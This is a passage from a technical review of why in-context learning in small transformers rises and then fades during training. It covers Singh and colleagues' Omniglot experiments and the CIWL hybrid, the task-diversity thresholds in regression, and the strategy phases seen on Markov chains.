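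To test whether transience also occurs with data other than drawings, Singh and colleagues built classes from the token embeddings of Meta's four original LLaMA models. They discarded tokens for single bytes or for characters from non-English languages, which left about 29,600. They then grouped these embeddings by similarity and kept 3,200 groups. They took the five tokens furthest from the center of each group to make each class as varied as possible. One group contained five spellings of "flag", and another contained "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne". Each group had a fixed label, like each character in the Omniglot task.

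They made two such datasets from each model, and ICL faded on all eight. ICL was also harder to obtain. It never appeared with one set of random starting weights, and it appeared only weakly with 1,600 classes of ten tokens.

Singh and colleagues attribute the lower peaks and faster fading to the smaller dataset, which had 16,000 item-label pairs compared with 32,000 in the main Omniglot experiment. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because the word-vector dataset had twice as many classes, and their own matched comparison suggests that the number of classes matters more than the number of pairs. A more likely reason is that the word vectors were fixed in advance, so the network could begin memorizing almost immediately, without first learning to recognize its inputs.

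Other, shorter runs used fixed embeddings for Omniglot, made by passing the drawings through a frozen image network that others had already trained. These runs show that the choice of test affects when the decline becomes visible. With 12,800 classes, the score on the flip test rose above 0.5 and then fell, while the score on the standard ICL test had not yet started to decline. A model can therefore begin to shift toward its stored labels well before the standard test shows any loss, so a flat curve on that test is weak evidence that ICL will last. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 in the standard test with another pair, such as 15 and 20, made little difference.

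### Do the two strategies compete for space?

Singh and colleagues found that wider models reached a higher ICL peak and lost the ability more slowly. This suggests that ICL may fade because its circuits compete with the IWL circuits for space in the residual stream. The embedding dimension sets how much the stream can carry, so the two should interfere less in a wider model.

But a wider model might be better at ICL even without competition between ICL and IWL. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained models of different widths on data that only one strategy could solve. For the ICL-only data, they reshuffled the labels in every sequence. For the IWL-only data, they kept the labels fixed but left the query's class out of the context. Greater width consistently improved IWL but did not consistently improve ICL.

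Wider models kept ICL longer, which makes the competition account more plausible, because they would be expected to abandon ICL sooner if width only improved IWL. Singh and colleagues concluded that wider models keep ICL longer because the circuits interfere less. Penalizing large weights in the MLP layers, where transformers seem to store much of their in-weights knowledge, also preserved ICL, which fits the same explanation.

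The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments measured what the circuits wrote to the residual stream. The ICL-only task may also be too easy to reveal a benefit of width. On very similar data, all four types of model that Kapl and colleagues trained came close to 100% accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that widening a similar transformer from 64 to 72 dimensions reduced ICL to chance at a Zipf exponent of 1. Their runs lasted only 100,000 steps, so a late peak in ICL could explain part of the discrepancy, but width clearly does not always help.

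In Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, the two circuits compete only through the loss they share, not for space. This can explain why one circuit fails to form, but it can't by itself explain why a working ICL circuit decays, because a smaller gradient slows learning without undoing it.

### Does transience occur in other experiments?

In the closest replication, Kapl and colleagues trained transformers on the same Omniglot task in 2026 for 40 million steps, with four random seeds instead of two. ICL again rose early and then declined gradually as IWL improved. Singh and colleagues also reproduced the effect in 2025 with their much smaller two-layer network. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, ICL coexisted in that network with the strategy that replaced it, whereas the longest runs in 2023 covered 1.6 billion sequences.

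Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, found transience in an even simpler network, with a single attention head followed by an MLP. The context contains 30 labeled points on a sphere, six from each of five classes. Each class has a hidden direction, and a point belongs to the class whose direction is closest to it. The network has to infer the label of a new point from the labeled ones. New directions in every context would leave the network nothing to memorize, so Dragutinović and colleagues generated all the training contexts from a pool of m sets of directions and tested ICL on sets outside the pool.

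The network is small enough that its weights reveal how it solves the task. At the peak of ICL, the weights resembled a solution that they had constructed by hand, in which the score of label c is

score(c) = k Σ Aᵢ, summed over the points with label c, where Aᵢ = exp(s xᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(s xⱼ·q)

Here xᵢ is a point in the context, q is the query, and k and s are numbers learned in training. Each point adds to the score of its own label, and points near the query count for more. With s = 0, all five labels would get the same score. Dragutinović and colleagues prove that this calculation is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the examples in the context, using a similarity function called a kernel. By the end of training, the weights no longer resembled this solution, while accuracy on the m familiar sets had kept improving.

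*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) used arithmetic instead. In each task, z is the remainder when ax + by is divided by 29. If a = 3 and b = 5, then x = 10 and y = 4 give 50, so z is 21. The model sees up to 32 examples of x, y and z but never a and b, so it has to infer the rule. When He and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on 256 of the 841 possible rules, its accuracy on new rules rose and then fell during training.

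*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) reports the same pattern in a regression task and calls it "forgetting". When transformers were trained on a fixed pool of linear functions, for some pool sizes the error on new functions fell as low as the error on familiar ones, then rose again. The effect was stronger when the functions had more inputs, and it persisted under different training settings.

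In all three tasks, transience depends on the size of the training pool:

| Pool of training tasks | ICL never fully develops | ICL develops, then fades | ICL lasts to the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of directions | 2 | 4 to 16 | 512 or more |
| Arithmetic rules (six layers) | Fewer than 256 | 256 | 512 |
| Linear functions | 64 or fewer | 128 to 2,048 | 4,096 or more |

The last column shows only what happened before training stopped. On Omniglot, more classes slowed the decline of in-context learning without preventing it, and larger pools may do the same here. The models in these experiments memorize a whole rule or function rather than the label of one item, but the rise and fall of in-context learning looks much the same.

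Transience also occurs in models that never form an induction head, such as the one-layer transformer in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which predicts draws from an urn. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports transience for Markov chains, and Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, find a version of it in kernel machines, whose features are fixed before training. As the amount of training data grows, a kernel machine first gets better at new tasks and then worse. Kernel machines have no residual stream and cannot build circuits, so competition for space cannot explain transience in general, though it may contribute in transformers.

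### When in-context learning stays

The clearest counterexample comes from Bryan Chan and colleagues, who trained their two-layer transformer on contexts that always contained the query's class. Both strategies could therefore solve every sequence, a case their theory leaves open. On synthetic data, ICL showed no sign of fading after millions of steps. On Omniglot, it weakened after a few million steps but never disappeared.

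The difference between the two experiments may explain the result. The synthetic context held a single pair, so its only label was always the right one, and the model did not need to match the query to a pair. Soft attention then does little harm, because no competing label dilutes the answer. The Omniglot context held two pairs, only one of them relevant, so imperfect matching could add to the loss. This fits Singh and colleagues' idea that soft attention puts ICL at a small disadvantage. The persistent case is also very easy, since the model only has to repeat the label it has just seen. Bryan Chan and colleagues could not check which strategy was better in the long run, because the networks they trained to measure ICL alone sometimes memorized the labels instead.

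Depth mattered in the arithmetic experiments, unlike on Omniglot. With 256 training rules, the four-layer transformer could still solve new rules at the end of training, while the two-layer one never learned to. He and colleagues think that a six-layer model has excess capacity that it eventually uses for memorizing. Their runs lasted only 200,000 steps, though, so the four-layer model might also have lost the ability with more training.

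Nguyen and Reddy had the same difficulty. They counted ICL as transient if accuracy reached 99% and later dropped to 90%. Some of their runs reached 99% but had not dropped to 90% when training ended. The speed of the drop depended on how strongly they penalized large weights in the attention layer, so changing this penalty can determine whether transience appears in an experiment of a given length.

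### How far does the 2023 result reach?

With only two runs per setting, the smaller differences in the 2023 sweeps, such as the lower peak with 18 layers, may be due to chance. The main finding is much better supported, because the two runs looked alike, ICL faded across model sizes and datasets, and Kapl and colleagues found the same decline with four seeds. Only a penalty on large weights seemed to stop the fading completely. The size of the models is a more serious limitation. The default transformer is tiny, and the word-vector experiment took its inputs from language models without testing whether those models lose ICL. Singh and colleagues suggest that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of ordinary text may have delayed the fading so much that nobody has noticed it in language models.

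The task also gives memorization an unusual advantage, because each character's label never changes. After enough training, the model can answer every query from its weights alone. In text, the right continuation of a word often depends on the document, so stored associations cannot completely replace the context. Ku and colleagues came closer to this situation with their 100 characters whose labels slowly changed, and in that experiment memorization faded instead of in-context learning.

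## What replaces in-context learning, and why did it appear at all?

In 2025, Singh and colleagues analyzed a small transformer to find what replaces in-context learning (ICL) when it fades. The replacement was context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), a hybrid that uses stored associations to choose among the labels in the context, rather than pure in-weights learning (IWL). ICL and CIWL used the same second layer, and the researchers argue that this overlap explains why ICL appears in the first place.

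Their network has two attention layers with eight heads each, 64-dimensional embeddings and no MLPs. They trained it on the enlarged Omniglot set of 12,800 classes, each with 20 drawings and one permanent label. A frozen image network first turns the drawings into vectors. The context holds two drawing-label pairs, one of which is always from the query's class.

### A hybrid takes over

At first the loss is flat and every test score is at chance. Then the second-layer heads start to match items, the ICL score jumps, and the score on the flip test, which swaps the two labels in the context, peaks. At this stage the network mostly follows the context. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, ICL and CIWL coexist while the flip score falls. The flip score passes 0.5, where the two strategies are equally strong, and ends at 0. The CIWL score ends near 1.

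The IWL test rules out pure recall as the explanation for a flip score of 0, because the network almost never gave the correct label when that label was missing from the context. When Singh and colleagues trained the network 16 times as long, its accuracy on these queries reached only 0.08%, where chance is about 0.008%.

A low IWL score can mislead, as it did with Musat and colleagues' transformer. Singh and colleagues checked for hidden associations by removing all the attention heads, which leaves only the direct path from the query's embedding to the output. That path chose the correct label from two options 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they removed the direct path and kept the heads, accuracy on the CIWL test fell only from 98.7% to 96.7%. The direct path therefore holds some weak associations, but the network barely depends on them.

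The same figures suggest why the network stops at the hybrid. A weak association is often enough to choose between two labels, but not to pick the right one out of 12,800. In this task the right label is always in the context, so the network gains almost nothing by learning the associations more precisely. This may also be why the IWL score rose so slowly in the 2023 experiments, where the right label was always in the context too.

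### How the hybrid finds the label

Suppose training always gave X the label 23. In the sequence B 23, Y 24, X, the second-layer heads attend from X to 23 and copy it to the output, even though 23 follows B. They predict 23 whenever the current item is X and 23 appears anywhere earlier, a pattern interpretability researchers call a skip-trigram.

To confirm that the heads copy what they attend to, Singh and colleagues switched off all but one second-layer head and set by hand how much it attended to each of the two labels. For each of the eight heads, accuracy rose almost exactly in step with the attention weight on the correct label.

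Next they removed the first layer's contribution to different parts of the second layer.

| What they removed from the trained network | Accuracy on the CIWL test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| The first layer's direct effect on the output | 98.5% |
| The first layer's input to second-layer queries | 95.4% |
| The first layer's input to second-layer values | 59.3% |
| The first layer's input to second-layer keys | 57.5% |

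Without the first layer's input to either the keys or the values, the network does little better than chance, which is 50%. This is odd, because a skip-trigram doesn't need two layers. Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on the same data, and it learned CIWL just as well, though it never developed ICL. An induction head does need an earlier layer to supply its keys, so the two-layer network's dependence on its first layer suggests that its version of CIWL is built from the parts of an induction circuit.

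The heads also attend less sharply than one might expect, putting about 0.8 of their attention on the correct label on average. Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads store the associations in superposition, with many overlapping in the same few dimensions, because 12,800 associations must fit into eight heads of eight dimensions each. Sharpening one head's attention improved its performance when it worked alone but often made the network worse when the other seven heads were active, which suggests that the heads depend on one another's imprecision. Singh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

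### The switch happens in the first layer

While ICL dominates, the first layer contains previous-token heads, as in an ordinary induction circuit. Later those heads stop attending to the previous token and each label attends mostly to itself, while the second layer hardly changes.

The same second layer can serve both strategies, as in the flip sequence X 24, Y 23, X. It looks for a label whose position carries information matching X. During the ICL stage, the first layer has copied "X came before" into the position of 24, so the second layer attends there and outputs 24. During the CIWL stage, the first layer no longer passes on the previous item. Singh and colleagues believe that it instead translates each label into something like the typical item that goes with it, though they could not confirm this directly because the heads' overlapping representations are hard to read. If so, the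 position of 23 holds a stand-in for X, which is why the second layer attends there and outputs 23.

Two transplant experiments support this account. Singh and colleagues saved copies of the network throughout training. In the first experiment, they gave every copy the second layer and output layer from the end of training. Apart from the initial flat stretch, the scores over training were almost the same as without the transplant, including the rise and fall of ICL. A second layer from the CIWL stage can therefore carry out ICL when paired with an earlier first layer. In the second experiment, they chose a moment in training and gave all later copies the embeddings and first layer from that moment. These copies behaved as the network had at that moment, even though their second layers came from later in training.

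In 2023, Singh and colleagues suspected that ICL and IWL compete for space in the residual stream. In this network, at least part of the competition is over first-layer attention. Nearly all of a label's attention goes either to the previous token or to itself, so a head that attends more to one must attend less to the other. This doesn't fully explain the switch, because the first layer has eight heads, and some could serve ICL while the rest serve CIWL, as they apparently do during the overlap.

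### Why in-context learning appears at all

Competition explains why ICL fades but not why it forms. To study this, Singh and colleagues trained the network on data that only ICL can solve, with the same 12,800 classes but new random labels in every sequence. Learning slowed greatly, and the loss stalled near 0.69, the level for guessing between the two labels in the context. ICL had appeared quickly on the ordinary data, even though stored associations also work there.

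They then gave a new network the second layer and output layer from the end of an ordinary run, held those weights fixed, and trained the rest on the ICL-only data. The network learned ICL quickly. This fits the 2024 clamping experiments, in which Singh and colleagues traced the plateau to three parts whose learning depends on one another. That second layer already does the matching and copying, so the network only has to learn the first layer.

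The result is open to question because ICL had been strong earlier in that ordinary run and could have shaped the second layer itself. For a stricter test, Singh and colleagues trained a network on CIWL-only data, in which the right label is always present but never next to a matching item. ICL doesn't help on such data, so it cannot have influenced the weights. They took second layers from many points in this run and trained the rest of the network on ICL-only data. ICL formed with second layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into the run. It did not form with earlier ones, presumably because they had not yet learned to match and copy, or with later ones, which Singh and colleagues suggest had become too specialized for CIWL.

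The timing suggests that CIWL and ICL train the second layer together, rather than CIWL building it first and ICL then reusing it. In the ordinary run, ICL was already present at about 3 million sequences, long before the CIWL-only run produced a usable second layer. Matching and copying help on every ordinary sequence under either strategy, so the second layer gets a useful training signal even before the first layer has settled into one of them.

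CIWL seems to help ICL develop more than ICL helps CIWL. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token throughout training, ICL never formed, but CIWL developed almost as usual, so the network does not need to learn ICL first.

CIWL can also prevent ICL from forming. Singh and colleagues took saved copies from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on ordinary data, where ICL works again. Copies from early in the run still went through a phase of ICL before CIWL took over, but copies from after CIWL had fully formed never developed ICL. Stored associations already gave the right answer, so there was little loss left for ICL to reduce. Singh and colleagues think this may explain why ICL never appears with some kinds of data. In their network, training on 1,600 classes with only five drawings each produced no ICL, probably because the network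 learned the associations too soon.

They conclude that ICL appears temporarily only if it reduces the loss, lies close to the path by which the network learns CIWL, and forms faster than CIWL does. They call the mixture of help and rivalry between the two "strategy coopetition", after a game theory term for cooperation between rivals.

One rival explanation is that the random starting weights happen to lie near an ICL solution. Singh and colleagues identified the three first-layer heads that ICL relied on in their main run, then retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off. ICL still appeared, slightly later, and faded a little more slowly, so it doesn't depend on one set of heads that happened to have favorable starting weights.

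### A loss function with four vectors

Singh and colleagues condensed these ideas into a toy model, which extends their 2024 model of a circuit whose parts multiply. It has four vectors, a, b, c and d, and each has a target value marked with a star. ICL needs a, b and c, while CIWL needs d, b and c. The vectors b and c stand for the shared second layer, and a and d stand for the two things the first layer can do. As Singh and colleagues write it, the loss is

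loss = (L_ICL + μ) · L_CIWL + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

where

L_ICL = ‖a\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

L_CIWL = ‖d\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

Here ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of the results. L_ICL and L_CIWL are each zero when the corresponding circuit is complete. The number μ is the small disadvantage ICL keeps even when its circuit is complete, and α sets how strongly the network is penalized for having both first-layer functions at once.

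They gave a, b and c 20 entries each and d 160, because larger vectors take longer to learn. They set μ and α to 0.1. In the simulation, L_ICL drops first and later rises again as d grows and a shrinks back to zero.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow if every target vector has length 1:

| What the model has learned | Loss with μ = 0.1 | Loss with μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 1 |
| ICL only | 0.1 | 0 |
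| Both, in full | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIWL only | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that b and c are already in place, and let s and t be the fractions of a\* and d\* that the model has learned. The loss is then

((1 − s)² + μ)(1 − t)² + α s² t²

Because ICL is faster, training first reaches a point near s = 1 and t = 0. The slope with respect to t there is −2μ, or −0.2. It would be −2.2 if the model had learned no ICL, so a working ICL circuit makes d grow about 11 times more slowly but doesn't stop it. As t increases, the last term begins to push s down. A smaller s leaves more loss for CIWL to remove, so d grows faster, which pushes s down further. With these values, there is no point along the way where training would settle, so the model ends at s = 0 and t = 1.

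The formula also reproduces the finding that complete CIWL prevents ICL. L_CIWL multiplies everything that ICL could improve, so when L_CIWL reaches zero, a no longer receives any useful signal.

The toy model predicted an effect that Singh and colleagues had not built in. In the simulation, L_CIWL briefly gets slightly worse just as ICL is nearly complete. When they looked again at the real network, they found a similar bump in its loss on the CIWL test. They suspect that the competition briefly pushes CIWL back, but they do not fully understand the bump. The toy model doesn't always behave this way, because with some random starts its vectors never left the initial plateau during the simulation.

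The general agreement is weaker evidence, because Singh and colleagues chose a loss with shared parts, competition and a permanent disadvantage for ICL, and a model with such a loss was likely to show a rise and a fall. The transformer experiments don't measure α, and the model doesn't specify the source of the disadvantage that μ represents. The model's prediction for μ = 0 is more useful. ICL is then as good as CIWL in the long run, the slope that makes d grow vanishes, and whichever strategy forms first should last. In 12 simulations with μ = 0, ICL no longer faded.

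### Making the match exact

To test this in a transformer, Singh and colleagues had to find out what puts ICL at a disadvantage. ICL has a harder match to make because it compares the query with a drawing in the context, usually a different drawing of the same character by another person, while CIWL compares the query with a label that is always the same. The researchers removed this difference by making the matching drawing in the context identical to the query. Each class still had 20 drawings across the dataset, so storing its label was as hard as before.

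ICL then lasted in the two-layer network, whose flip score rose to 1 and stayed there for about 20 million sequences. By that point, CIWL had replaced ICL in the ordinary network.

Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 12-layer transformer from their 2023 work, replacing all three context drawings of the query's class with the query image itself. Over about 400 million sequences, the flip score of the model trained this way showed no sign of falling, while the ordinary model's had begun to decline. But ICL fades much more slowly in this larger transformer, and it had not disappeared from the ordinary model when the runs stopped. The longest 2023 runs were four times as long, so the first model's score could still fall later.

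The experiment also refines the 2023 idea that softmax attention puts ICL at a small disadvantage. Softmax attention alone is unlikely to explain ICL's disadvantage relative to CIWL, because CIWL in the small network also copies labels through softmax attention, with only about 0.8 of the weight on the right label. The disadvantage seems to come from the variation between drawings, which makes ICL's match less exact and puts more weight on the wrong pair.

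Besides changing the long-run loss, however, identical drawings probably make ICL quicker to learn. In the toy model, faster learning alone cannot preserve ICL, because any positive μ eventually lets d grow. But in a real run of limited length, a much slower takeover would look the same as a permanent halt. Singh and colleagues didn't measure each strategy's remaining loss separately, so the experiment shows that identical drawings protect ICL, but not whether they do so by removing its disadvantage completely.

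### How far does one small network support the claim?

When Singh and colleagues varied the random starting weights and the order of the data across several runs, the basic pattern stayed the same and only its timing changed. The pattern is less robust in other set-ups.

Whether the two-layer network develops ICL depends on how it encodes positions. The main version learns a separate vector for each position. The network did not develop ICL at all with the fixed wave-like encoding of the 2022 and 2023 experiments or the rotary encoding that many language models use. Singh and colleagues suggest that these encodings make it hard for a small network to form previous-token heads. Larger networks learn ICL without learned position vectors, so the failure may be due to the network's small size. The small network's need for these vectors also means that the network they analyzed most closely differs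 from the larger ones in the layer where the switch happens.

Adding MLPs gave similar results in the main setting but not everywhere. With 12,800 classes and only five drawings per class, ICL appeared, faded and then returned. With few classes and few drawings, pure IWL became much stronger. So CIWL may be the end point mainly for networks without MLPs, or for tasks with too many classes to memorize. Singh and colleagues restricted their main analysis to networks without MLPs because, they say, the return of ICL makes it hard to tell what small models with MLPs converge to.

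Whether ICL needs help from CIWL also depends on the task. Their similar 2024 network, trained on only 50 classes with one drawing each, learned ICL without it. So did the simplified transformer of Muşat and colleagues and the deeper models of Kapl and colleagues. CIWL's help is therefore best understood as a way to shorten a training plateau that can be very long when there are thousands of varied classes.

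Musat and colleagues found the opposite relation, with the in-weights circuit weakening the training signal for the induction head. The two results are compatible, because in their network the memorized associations went straight from the query to the output and shared nothing with the induction head. One of their 28 possible directions of change does resemble CIWL, in which a second-layer head attends from the query to the query's usual partner in the context. That direction did not grow noticeably, probably because the network had only eight associations to store and the direct route was easier.

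Their three-layer experiment supports the principle that shared parts lead to cooperation. Different starting weights led to different induction heads. The boundary between the starting weights that led to each head was blurred when two heads shared their first part, and sharp when they used the layers in conflicting ways. The experiment adds only one more small network without MLPs, but all its circuits were versions of ICL, so the principle may not be specific to CIWL.

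CIWL can replace ICL only where the context narrows down the possible labels. In the Omniglot task that Ku and colleagues used, every character has the label 0 or 1, so the labels in the context do little to narrow the choice. ICL still declined in favor of stored associations when the labels were permanent, so CIWL is not the only possible successor. Ku and colleagues also raise the possibility that early ICL helps a network store associations later. They compare this to the Baldwin effect in evolution, in which abilities that individuals acquire during their lives guide what their descendants inherit. In the small network, CIWL developed almost normally when blocking the previous-token heads prevented ICL. This is evidence against the idea, but Ku and colleagues have harder tasks in mind.

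The race is the most general part of the account, since ICL appears only if the competing mechanism forms slowly enough. Gibson and colleagues found the same dependence on speed in transformers that predict random sequences, although they describe the competing subcircuits as distinct and say the network blends their predictions. The shared second layer is a more specific part of the account. It can't explain transience in kernel machines or in the one-layer transformer of *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, because neither has a second layer.

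## What happens when a model can memorize whole tasks instead of labels?

In the experiments on handwritten characters, in-weights learning stored one label per item. A model can also store whole rules, such as a straight line that relates one number to another. A model that has memorized a pool of tasks still needs the context to identify which rule applies. A model that generalizes instead uses the context to estimate the rule from scratch, so its answer doesn't have to come from the training tasks. Memorizing tasks is closer to context-constrained in-weights learning than to pure recall, because it relies on both stored rules and the context.

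### Two predictors for one regression problem

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul et al., 2023) studied this choice with linear regression, where the best predictor of each kind has an exact formula. A task is a vector w of eight numbers. Each input x is also a vector of eight random numbers, and its target y is w·x plus random noise with variance σ² = 0.25. A sequence contains up to 16 input-target pairs from the same task.

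Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew a pool of T task vectors from a normal distribution, and every training sequence used a task from this pool. Each sequence had new inputs and noise, so the model could memorize the tasks but not the sequences. They tested the model on tasks from the pool and on new tasks from the same normal distribution.

If the T tasks in the pool are the only possible ones, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of them:

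w_mem = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the pairs in the context. The formula is the memorizing predictor, which gives almost no weight to tasks that fit the context badly.

If w can be any vector from the normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression, which fits a line to the context and pulls the result slightly toward zero:

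w_gen = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs in the context, y holds their targets and I is the identity matrix. This generalizing predictor contains no training task. Both formulas come from Bayes' rule and differ only in the prior, which is the pool in one and the normal distribution in the other.

A one-dimensional example shows how they differ. Suppose the pool contains only w = 1 and w = −1, and the targets have no noise.

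| Context (x, y) | True w | Memorizing estimate | Generalizing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| (1, 0.4), (2, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| (1, 1), (2, 2) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

On the new task, w = 0.4, a second example moves the memorizing estimate further from the true value because it rules out w = −1 and leaves only w = 1. On the familiar task, the memorizing estimate is exact after two examples, while ridge regression still slightly underestimates w. The memorizing predictor therefore has the lower training loss, and a network that only minimized this loss would learn to memorize the training tasks.

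### How many tasks does generalization need?

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences, varying the number of tasks in the training pool. With up to about 64 tasks, the model matched the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With larger pools, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor.

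To find a threshold, the researchers kept the task pool fixed and increased the amount of training data. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, more data moved the model's predictions away from ridge regression. With 32,768 or more, more data moved them closer to it. The second result is surprising because ridge regression had a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor at that size.

The network might have been memorizing the tasks imprecisely, which would blur the pool and make it resemble the normal distribution. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each task in the memorizing formula with a small cloud of similar tasks, sized to work best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

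The threshold also depends on the problem and the network. It roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with eight dimensions to 2¹⁶ with 32. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. In a smaller transformer with four layers, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or width raised it. Widening the eight-layer model did not change the threshold.

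Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, found a similar threshold mathematically for attention without the softmax in the limit of many dimensions. The model switches from memorizing to generalizing when the number of tasks is proportional to the number of dimensions. Raventós and colleagues saw the same proportionality in transformers. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the training dynamics of a closely related model at finite size. With ten dimensions and ten training prompts, the error on new tasks rose during training while the training error fell to nearly zero. With 100 prompts, both errors fell. The change is not a sharp phase transition at these sizes. Each prompt has its own task and stays fixed during training, so the model may be memorizing prompts rather than tasks.

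Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, let the new tasks differ systematically from the training tasks. They found that a larger pool of training tasks could increase the error on the new tasks when the two sets were poorly aligned.

### Is the threshold a matter of too little training?

Below the threshold, generalization was often temporary. The small transformer first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call this the "transient ridge phenomenon" in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the time of closest approach was proportional to T^0.47, where T is the pool size, so doubling the pool multiplied that time by about 1.4.

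This rule held up to 1,024 tasks. With larger pools, the distance to ridge regression was still falling after 2 million steps. Under the rule, the turning point for 4,096 tasks would have come only about twice as late as for 1,024. Raventós and colleagues take this as evidence that training works differently above the threshold. They also note that the learning rate shrank during these runs, so they could have missed a very late turn.

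Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, calculate how much data memorization needs. In their model, each document has one of T topics, and a topic is a fixed probability for each of V words. The memorizing predictor identifies the topic, while the generalizing one counts the words so far and adds one to each count. An ideal learner that sees N documents of L words each has an average loss above that of the memorizing predictor by about

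T(V − 1) / (2NL)

With 512 topics, a vocabulary of 32 words and documents of 128 words, the learner needs about 6,200 documents to reduce this excess to 0.01. With 8,192 topics, it needs about 99,000. One-layer transformers followed the same scale. With a vocabulary of 64 words, they matched the memorizing predictor at 32 topics and the generalizing predictor at 8,192.

The excess goes to zero for any finite number of topics. Given unlimited data and training, a sufficiently flexible network should therefore always memorize eventually. If generalization is permanent above some pool size, that must be because the network or its training is limited. The most detailed evidence about these limits comes from experiments on Markov chains.

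### Four strategies for Markov chains

A Markov chain moves randomly among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to predict every next state in sequences from a pool of K random chains with ten states each. Gibson and colleagues used the same task to study the circuits inside the network.

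The strategies differ in two ways. A model can memorize the chains in the pool or estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone. It can also use single-state statistics, meaning how often each state occurs, or pair statistics, meaning how often one state follows another. Gibson and colleagues write the two generalizing predictors as

- single-state: P(next is s) = (n_s + 1) / (n + C)
- pair: P(next is s) = (m_s + 1) / (m + C)

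where C is the number of states, n is the length of the sequence so far and n_s counts the occurrences of s. The number m counts how often the current state has already been followed by something, and m_s counts how often that was s. The two memorizing predictors are weighted averages over the chains in the pool, as in regression. The weight of a chain depends on how probable the observed states are under it (single-state) or how probable the observed transitions are (pair).

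Suppose the pool has two chains, each with states A and B, and the sequence is A B A B A B A. One chain switches state 90% of the time, and the other stays in the same state 90% of the time.

| Predictor | Probability that B comes next |
|---|---|
| Single-state, generalizing | 44% |
| Pair, generalizing | 80% |
| Single-state, memorizing | 50% |
| Pair, memorizing | 90% |

The single-state memorizing predictor stays at 50% because both chains visit A and B equally often, so the state frequencies don't identify which chain produced the sequence. The pair version assigns nearly all its probability to the switching chain and therefore uses that chain's exact 90%.

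The pair-based memorizing predictor also has the lowest loss on the training chains, because identifying one of K known chains takes less evidence than estimating 90 unknown probabilities. Gibson and colleagues calculate that, with 128 chains, it gets close to its best loss after about 100 states of context, while the pair-based generalizing predictor needs around 10,000 states to reach a comparable loss.

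### Reading the strategy from outputs

Gibson and colleagues compared the transformer's predictions with those of the four predictors throughout training, using sequences from both training chains and new chains. At almost every point, the transformer's predictions were close to those of one of the four. They call the regions where each predictor dominates G₁, G₂, M₁ and M₂, where G stands for generalizing, M for memorizing, 1 for single-state statistics and 2 for pair statistics.

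Park and colleagues used two other tests. In the first, they shuffled the sequence, which destroys the pair statistics but preserves how often each state appears. If the predictions barely change, the model is using single-state statistics. In the second, they gave the model a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of fresh random chains. A model that generalizes should be about equally close to both.

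They also described each model as a mixture of the four predictors and fitted the proportions, with a nearly perfect fit. Proportions fitted only on sequences from familiar chains also predicted how well the model would do on new chains, including the decline when generalization faded. The decline therefore comes from a shift in strategy that is already happening on the training data, where it can't be seen in the smoothly falling loss.

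### The circuit behind each phase

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one connection at a time with its average over a batch and measured how much the predictions changed. They also measured where the attention layers attended.

| Phase | First attention layer | Second attention layer | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Spread evenly over the sequence | Not needed | The first MLP converts the frequencies into probabilities |
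| M₁ | Spread evenly over the sequence | Minor role | Both MLPs combine the frequencies with the current state and retrieve a stored chain |
| G₂ | Previous state | States that followed earlier occurrences of the current state | The average of those states gives the probabilities |
| M₂ | Previous state | Spread evenly over the sequence | The second MLP retrieves a stored chain |

The attention patterns identify G₂ and M₂, but G₁ and M₁ both spread their attention evenly in the first layer, so they can be told apart only by their outputs.

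G₂ uses an induction head. Because the current state can appear several times earlier in the sequence, the head averages over the states that followed it instead of copying a single item. M₂ uses what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer gives every pair of neighboring states its own code. The second attention layer averages these codes into a single task vector, and the second MLP combines it with the current state to look up the probabilities of the next state.

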